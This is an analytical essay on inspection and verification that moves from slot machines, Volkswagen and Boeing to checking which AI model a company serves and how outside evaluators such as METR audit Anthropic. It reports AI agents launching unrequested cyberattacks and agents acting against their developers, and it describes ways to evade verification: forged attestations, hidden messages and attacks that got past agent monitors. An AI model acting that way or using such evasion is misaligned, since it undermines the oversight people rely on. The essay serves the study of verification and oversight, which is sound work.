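Regulators of slot machines have solved a much narrower version of the correspondence problem. The manufacturer gives a laboratory the machine, its source code and the tools for building the program from that code. Nevada's regulator runs its own laboratory, while many other jurisdictions use private ones. Engineers review the code, check the odds and confirm that the source code produces the program in the machine. The regulator then adds the approved program's fingerprint to a list.

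On the casino floor, an inspector can open a machine, read its memory with a separate device and compare the fingerprint with the list. The inspector needs a separate device because a rigged machine could report the approved fingerprint instead of its own. Afterwards the inspector puts a seal over the memory. If 20 of a casino's 2,000 machines run an altered program, checking 100 at random gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

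Nevada had learned that approving the original program wasn't enough. In 1989 its regulators found that American Coin had altered the programs in its video poker machines to prevent players from winning the biggest jackpots. A few years later Ronald Harris, an engineer at the regulator, rigged machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. He reportedly did this through the equipment inspectors used to check the machines. With the fingerprint check, regulators therefore rely much less on the manufacturer and more on the laboratory and the inspectors' tools, which also need to be checked.

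The system works largely because a slot machine is so limited. It runs a fairly small program, the regulations mostly concern odds, and the manufacturer needs approval before changing it. Both the manufacturer and the casino need a licence, so neither can easily refuse an inspection. A 5G base station runs far more software, which changes often. An AI service is even harder to check because its customers never have physical access to the machine it runs on.

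### Which AI model is running

An AI company could let evaluators test one model and then serve its customers another, either to deceive or to save money by compressing the model. In 2024 Stanford researchers statistically compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the original weights, which anyone can download. They detected a difference in 11 of the services. The test needs no special access to the service, but it needs a reference copy of the model, and the companies with the most advanced models do not publish theirs.

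Inspectors could instead take a fingerprint of the weights, as they do with a slot machine's program. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills two terabytes, which a computer processing two gigabytes a second could fingerprint in about 17 minutes. But a match shows only that the right file is in storage, and the chips may have loaded a different one. The fingerprint also changes completely if the company adjusts a single weight, so inspectors cannot use it to tell a trivial correction from a new model. They would need separate fingerprints for the instructions and tools that the company adds to the model, because these can change its behaviour considerably.

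#### Asking the chip

With hardware attestation, a chip reports what software it has loaded. It computes fingerprints of the software and signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since the H100. In 2024 tests, the protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, a small enough slowdown for ordinary commercial use.

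Attestation is weaker against the machine's owner, who can open the case. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. A rival government would also have to trust the chip's designer and factory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for rival states, therefore does not rely on attestation alone. It assumes that guards, cameras and random inspections will protect the hardware, and that each side will distrust any chip it did not make.

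#### Running a sample again

Inspectors can rely less on the operator's chips if they repeat some of the work on other machines. The operator keeps a record of every request and answer, the inspectors choose some at random, and a separate computer runs the declared model on the same requests. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

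With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If the operator falsifies only one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 3%. The method is therefore likely to detect that an operator has replaced the model for many customers, but unlikely to detect a few secret requests.

The two computers may also disagree even when everyone is honest. AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding enough to change a word of the output. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that this is manageable if both computers use the same random numbers to choose each word. With this method, the researchers could reliably detect a heavily compressed model from about 300 tokens of its output.

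Some false alarms would remain. If one honest record in 100,000 failed the check and inspectors tested 3,200 a day, an honest operator would set off an alarm about once a month. The system overview warns that a cheating operator could pass off a violation as a malfunction, and that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating. It suggests that the two sides test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

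#### Recording the traffic

Recomputation fails if the operator can invent the records. To prevent this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each tap fingerprints the traffic as it passes and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic and must later produce whatever parts the inspectors pick, in a secure facility much like the neutral data centre that Harack proposed. The inspectors could detect an invented record because it would not match the fingerprint from the tap.

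The design does not require a processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the fingerprints. The device also removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of the data. Where it must replace part of a message with random numbers, the two sides generate the numbers together so that neither can choose them.

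Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. They have published a specification but no results from a working device. Storage may become a larger expense. Chat services often send each token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, so a site producing 10 million tokens a second would have to store more than 170 terabytes a day in wrappers alone.

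The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but they would not prevent the work itself. They also depend on guards to make sure that there is no other cable and that nobody walks out with a storage drive. Customers' requests could also contain hidden messages, a problem left for later research.

The design in the system overview combines taps with random recomputation in an isolated facility. The equipment is meant to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For a data centre with $5 billion of hardware, 1% would be $50 million. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these targets.

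#### Proving the answer mathematically

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a trusted computer to repeat the work. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint. With each answer, the company produces a short proof that the committed model generated that answer from a given request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false proof is practically impossible to make if the cryptography is sound.

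The proof is slow to produce. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, a run that a modern AI chip can normally complete in under a second. The largest models have many times more weights. Companies could reduce the total computation by proving only a random sample of answers, but the system overview still treats such proofs as a fallback until they mature. A proof also covers only the answer it comes with, so inspectors would still need the network taps, or something like them, to find out whether the company had run anything else.

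## How much inspection adds when the inspected party is trusted

Almost every kind of inspection relies on the inspected party for something, even when the inspector suspects that party of cheating. One exception is checking a mathematical proof, which anyone can do without relying on the company that produced it.

Trusting people can mean believing that they are honest, or it can mean relying on their word, records or equipment without checking, which is what engineers mean by a "trusted" computer. Either kind of trust can exist without the other. A shopkeeper who believes the cashier is honest may still count the till every evening, and a city official may rely on a spreadsheet of fares typed up by a taxi company's staff even though he thinks the owner is a crook.

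The official probably never decided to rely on the owner. This kind of reliance arises from practical arrangements, most of them made for sensible reasons. At the Iranian military site of Parchin, the host's technicians took the samples. In the British-Norwegian exercise, the hosts supplied the instruments to protect their secrets. Data-centre operators keep the usage records because they need them for billing. The inspected party can also influence the conditions of a test, even if only by knowing the date, as a taxi company can by resetting its meters the night before an inspection.

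### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule can show how much an inspector learns from a clean inspection as well as from a refusal. Let *π* be the chance of a breach before the inspection and *d* the chance that the inspection catches a breach if there is one. If honest parties never set off false alarms, then

chance of a breach after a clean result = *π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)].

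Suppose the inspector starts with a 20% suspicion of cheating and visits ten of 100 sites. If a cheat would be in breach at five of the 100, the chance of detection, *d*, is 41.6%, and a clean result lowers the suspicion to 12.7%. But if a cheat could always supply clean evidence, *d* would be zero and the suspicion would stay at 20% after the same ten visits.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a party in breach has found a way to make every inspection come out clean. One clean result then lowers the suspicion of a breach from 20% to 15%, and six lower it to 7.6%. If the results had been independent, six would have lowered it to about 1%. Further inspections add little, since even a thousand clean results would leave the suspicion at 7%. Halving the 30% chance would help more, lowering the suspicion after six clean results to 4.4%.

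If the inspected party is a friend and the initial suspicion is only 1%, a clean result from the original inspection, which has a 41.6% chance of catching a breach, lowers that suspicion to about 0.6%. The evidence is as strong as it was for the first party, but there was much less doubt to remove. An inspector would find a breach about once in 12 inspections of parties like the first and about once in 240 inspections of friends.

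False alarms make the difference larger. If 1% of honest parties set off an alarm, an alarm is genuine 91% of the time when the initial suspicion was 20%, but only 30% of the time when it was 1%. Inspectors therefore have good reason to look for an innocent explanation first when a friend sets off an alarm, and a friend who is cheating can take advantage of this.

A cheap check that a friend cannot influence is probably still worth keeping, for two reasons. The 1% estimate deserves little confidence if it comes from years of clean results that the friend supplied, and the friend may be behaving well partly because inspectors visit. There is much more to learn from inspecting a rival, but a rival that is cheating will also try harder to control the evidence, so inspectors should usually make their evidence more independent before they pay for more visits.

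### Volkswagen's test results

American car regulation relies heavily on evidence from carmakers. Before selling a model, a manufacturer applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate, submitting its own test results and a list of devices that alter the emission controls. The EPA repeats the tests on some of the cars at its own laboratory, choosing some at random and others because of a specific concern. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer tests some that belong to customers and reports those results too, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018).

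The EPA tested Volkswagen's diesels in its own laboratory, with its own staff, rollers and gas analysers, but it still relied on the company not to build a car that behaved differently during a test. The engine software recognised the official tests, as the firmware study described earlier confirmed, so the diesels ran cleanly in the EPA's tests just as they had in Volkswagen's.

The evidence against Volkswagen came from outside the certification system. The ICCT, a research group on vehicle pollution, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road.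 They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times that amount. The university later confirmed that both were Volkswagens (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)). The third car stayed within the limit on every route except the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

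The two Volkswagens also passed a test on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The engineers had compared their portable instruments with the laboratory's, so faulty instruments were unlikely to explain the road results. The clean results on the rollers made it unlikely that the cars were broken. The engines had also been warm on the road, and a warm engine normally pollutes less than one starting from cold. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and confined their conclusions to the three cars.

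Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's tests showed the update made little difference. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. That month the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, which it said emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

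The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing Volkswagen's cheating: diesels were a very small share of American cars and did not seem to need special attention, the company had not disclosed the software, and the agency had used only the standard tests. Outside experts added that everyone had assumed the penalties and the damage to a company's reputation would deter fraud. Regulators relied on the carmakers partly because they believed them to be honest, or at least too cautious to cheat.

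The regulator's enforcement history gave it little basis for a suspicion as low as 1%, even though some illegal devices result from poor design rather than fraud. The inspector general lists six enforcement cases over such devices between 1973 and 2003, involving most of the largest companies in the American market. One of them, in 1974, was against Volkswagen, for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars.

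### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The EPA carried out some of the tests itself, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the inspecting. At Boeing, these employees, known as authorized representatives, checked designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

One of the designs was the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. It had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people in total.

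The Department of Transportation OIG, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process allowed the FAA to approve a design without knowing some of what Boeing knew about it.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records, mostly from Boeing, the FAA and airlines. They found several cases in which authorized representatives knew about safety problems and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about repeated activation of MCAS (Business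 Jet Traveler). The concerns never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes.

The representatives were not necessarily dishonest. In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Delaying an aircraft might please the FAA, but Boeing decided on their promotions.

Some people at Boeing seem to have hidden information deliberately. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing also discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House inquiry, the company concealed this from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

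Government employees were not fully independent either. The House staff found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. Taking work back from a manufacturer therefore only partly solves the problem if the regulator's managers share the manufacturer's priorities.

#### The reforms

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA can also impose larger fines on companies that put pressure on those employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations, two of which it lists as still open. One of those two concerns new technology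 in existing aircraft models, such as MCAS.

The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It took over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA gave the authority back to Boeing (Funk (2026), in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*).

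Alternating weeks of inspection between the FAA and Boeing was a sensible experiment because it gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's. If Boeing's inspectors had been passing aircraft that the FAA's would have stopped, the weekly figures should have differed. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful until it ended. The trial also tested only whether Boeing could spot a badly built aircraft. The fault in MCAS was in the design, so every MAX had it, and a perfect final inspection would have confirmed that each aircraft matched the faulty design.

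### Why regulators rely on the companies they inspect

One good reason for regulators to rely on companies is expertise. The people who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best. An FAA engineer who has to learn the system from documents may miss a problem that its designer would see at once. Aviation authorities around the world delegate work to manufacturers for this reason, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Flying became much safer over that period, so delegation did not cause a general decline in safety.

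Accepting manufacturers' test results is also cheaper than repeating every test, which would roughly double the cost and usually give the same answer. A regulator with a fixed budget does better to accept most of the results and use its own inspectors where the risk is greatest. According to Funk, the head of the FAA argued in July 2026 that the returned authority would free his inspectors to look for defects earlier in production.

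The best reason to trust an inspected company may be that trust encourages candour. A company that expects punishment for every admission will stop making them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports have revealed hazards that no inspector would have seen from the ground. The reviewers of Huawei's source code in Banbury likewise needed the company's cooperation to get the code at all.

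However, a company's candour is a much stronger reason to rely on it for bad news than for good news. A company seldom gains by inventing a fault in its own product, so an inspector can usually believe an admission. The inspector learns much less from an assurance that all is well, because a company may give one whether or not its product has a fault. Under its arrangement with Boeing, the FAA used the representatives mainly to certify compliance, and it did not require them to report their concerns until the reforms.

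### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Regulators might be able to keep the expertise of private inspectors while removing companies' influence over them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an annual report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the comparison group of a trial reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

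The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. They typically came about ten days after the auditor.
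- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants still audited under the old system, to check the accuracy of the ordinary audits. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the engineers found only 19% in that range. Presumably a reading just under the limit looked more believable than a very low one.

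Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

The averages from the trial also show how much the regulator could learn from a clean report, assuming that auditors never reported a lawful reading as unlawful. Under the old system, 44% of readings were really over the limit, and a clean report lowered the chance of a violation only to 34%. For particles, it lowered the chance only from 59% to 56%. Under the new system, a clean report lowered the chance from about 39% to 8%.

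About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit, so better evidence changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

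Duflo and colleagues made the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change mattered. The researchers think the changes supported one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer one the engineers who did the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

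The trial is still the best evidence that inspectors' accuracy depends on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. Those questions apply equally to the evaluators that AI companies pay. Randomly assigning evaluators to a large AI company would be harder, though, because few evaluators have the skills and each needs time to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client.

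### Remedies for dependence

#### Surprise checks

Random re-checks can be effective even when fairly rare. A Gujarat audit team may audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each report had a separate 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check would be about 96%.

Surprise helps only if inspectors vary whatever the cheat uses to recognise an inspection. An unannounced visit to Volkswagen would not have helped, because its software detected tests by the pattern of driving, not the date. In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car in any conditions drivers would reasonably expect to meet. It began to vary the standard tests and measure emissions on the road. By January 2017 it had accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

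Domestic regulators can do this because the law lets them. Inspectors who visit a rival state need visas and escorts, and even the Stockholm Document gave the host up to 36 hours to let them in. That is too little time to hide an army division easily, but an operator can replace the software in a data centre much faster.

#### Independent measurement

West Virginia University's testing contract was worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). By January 2017 the American case against Volkswagen had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties. This comparison overstates the usual value of independent testing, since most such studies find nothing so dramatic, but a regulator could pay for a great many of them with a small part of the penalties.

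The engineers could work cheaply because diesel cars and public roads are readily available. Inspectors cannot rent missiles, audit papers or unreleased AI models, so they need a source of evidence that the inspected party does not control, such as satellite images, or one that both sides can monitor, such as a network cable with a jointly designed tap. Without such a source, inspectors will still depend partly on the inspected party, however many visits they make.

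#### Whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal things that no measurement would. After an inquiry that began with whistleblowers, the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test while the 737 MAX was grounded. The test measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and an FAA official could not have detected Boeing's influence from the reaction times alone.

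Whistleblowers often come forward late. Senate staff began to hear from them in April 2019, weeks after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. At Volkswagen, an employee told California's regulators about the software in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions, but by then the regulators had known about the road tests for more than a year. Engineers at both companies had known about the problems long before. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence of compliance, though rewards and legal protection could bring some forward sooner.

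#### Liability

Heavy penalties may not make up for weak inspection, because the penalty needed could be more than the company can pay. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a company with a 1% chance of getting caught will comply only if the loss is more than 99 times the gain.

Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in penalties was about $7,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars in the American case. It did not deter the company because Volkswagen evidently did not expect to be caught. Boeing's earlier penalties were far too small to matter. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle many FAA enforcement cases, about 0.015% of its gross profits over the five years in which most of the violations occurred. The House staff also report that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead.

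Larger fines also give a company more reason to hide what it knows. Regulators can reduce this effect by punishing concealment much more heavily than the fault itself, as NASA's reporting system does on a small scale by sparing pilots who come forward. Between rival states, no court can impose either penalty. The inspecting state can threaten sanctions or withdraw from an agreement, but it must first be confident that there was a breach, which still requires evidence that the other side could not have arranged.

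## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if the company that built it gives them access. In 2026 several companies did so, though no American law required it. These arrangements are the main test so far of whether inspection by consent can work for AI.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had recently launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

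In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, though he acknowledged that verifying compliance would be hard. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

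Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside the largest banks. American bank examiners have a legal right of access, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business, but the examiners must keep most of their findings secret. Evaluators embedded in an AI company can publish their conclusions but cannot order the company to do anything.

Bank supervision also shows that examiners who work inside a company may not cover all of it. In 2012 one JPMorgan Chase unit lost about $6.2 billion on trades it had made largely from London. About a hundred American examiners worked inside the bank at the time, but none were based in that unit's offices.

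### The October terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving this kind of access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them report their conclusions.

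Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the publication terms. Anthropic cannot block METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

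Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its first large assessment of Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR can afford to work without a fee because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

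That assessment ran from 12 August, before Amodei made his proposal, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is a little more than half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI.

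METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models take over more of the work of building their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

METR published its results on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

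The published part of the case rests on an index that combines many test results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about the tests, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The tests also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, so they provide less evidence about open-ended research.

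METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these polls little weight. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

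#### Did METR use the unreleased models?

Press accounts leave it unclear how much access METR had to Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, which could mean that it had some access. Brinsa is more definite, writing that METR neither requested nor received access to try the models.

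*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length METR's description of its access. METR lists measurements from several stages of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews, but does not mention using a model. The list may be incomplete, since METR introduces it with the word "including", but it agrees with Brinsa's account and does not contradict Lorica's. METR therefore appears to have seen the scores of unreleased models without testing the models itself.

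This is like reading the taxi company's log of meter tests without driving a cab. The log is more useful than one drive for judging a trend over two years. But repeating even a few of the tests would have given METR some check on the scores.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with METR's statement that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

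Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, while the October terms allow it to redact only narrow categories. Perhaps the two sides agreed to the broader terms before the assessment began in August. If the narrower terms apply next time, readers should see more of the evidence, unless Anthropic interprets the categories broadly.

According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. He may well be right, and if so, this is the same secrecy trade-off that arms-control negotiators face.

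### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR can read a private version. Both versions of the August 2026 report addressed whether AI had made Anthropic's research twice as fast as it would be without AI.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this judgment. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than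 two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. A reader who took "not yet" to mean 1.3 would have had a very different impression from someone who had seen the figure of 1.97.

METR's later finding that progress had doubled is also consistent with the public statement. Suppose models are improving at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that help, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation is rough because the old rate already included some help from AI and test scores are not the same as research speed.

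Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that "dramatic acceleration", as Anthropic's policy defines it, seemed already to have arrived. Anthropic wrote the rule and decides for itself when a model has crossed the threshold, so an outside opinion is useful even if it isn't binding.

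METR had been more critical of the previous report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on tests it had run on the model. It expected Anthropic to change the public report in response but had no way to force a change.

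Both reviews gave the public information that Anthropic's own reports had not, but they arrived late. METR published its opinion of the July models in November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. If progress really had doubled in speed, those sixteen weeks brought as many improvements as thirty-two weeks would have at the earlier pace.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The US government had meanwhile asked the whole industry for something similar. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

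The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December the six companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

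These pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking them and no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who publishes nothing for years. The pledge also lets each company hire its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat before the trial there changed it.

Some of the signatories had already given outside evaluators access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to the evaluators' conclusions. This suggests that AI companies can be inspected without heavy redaction, though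 the pilot may have required less sensitive evidence than a study of how Anthropic trains its models would.

OpenAI later let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic for three weeks in March and had found several there. These short visits produced some of the clearest results of the year, probably because they tested only whether an attack could get past the monitor. The evaluators also ran the tests themselves.

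### Levels of assurance

An "external auditor" could be anything from one consultant with a questionnaire to a permanent team with access to every computer. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such audits.

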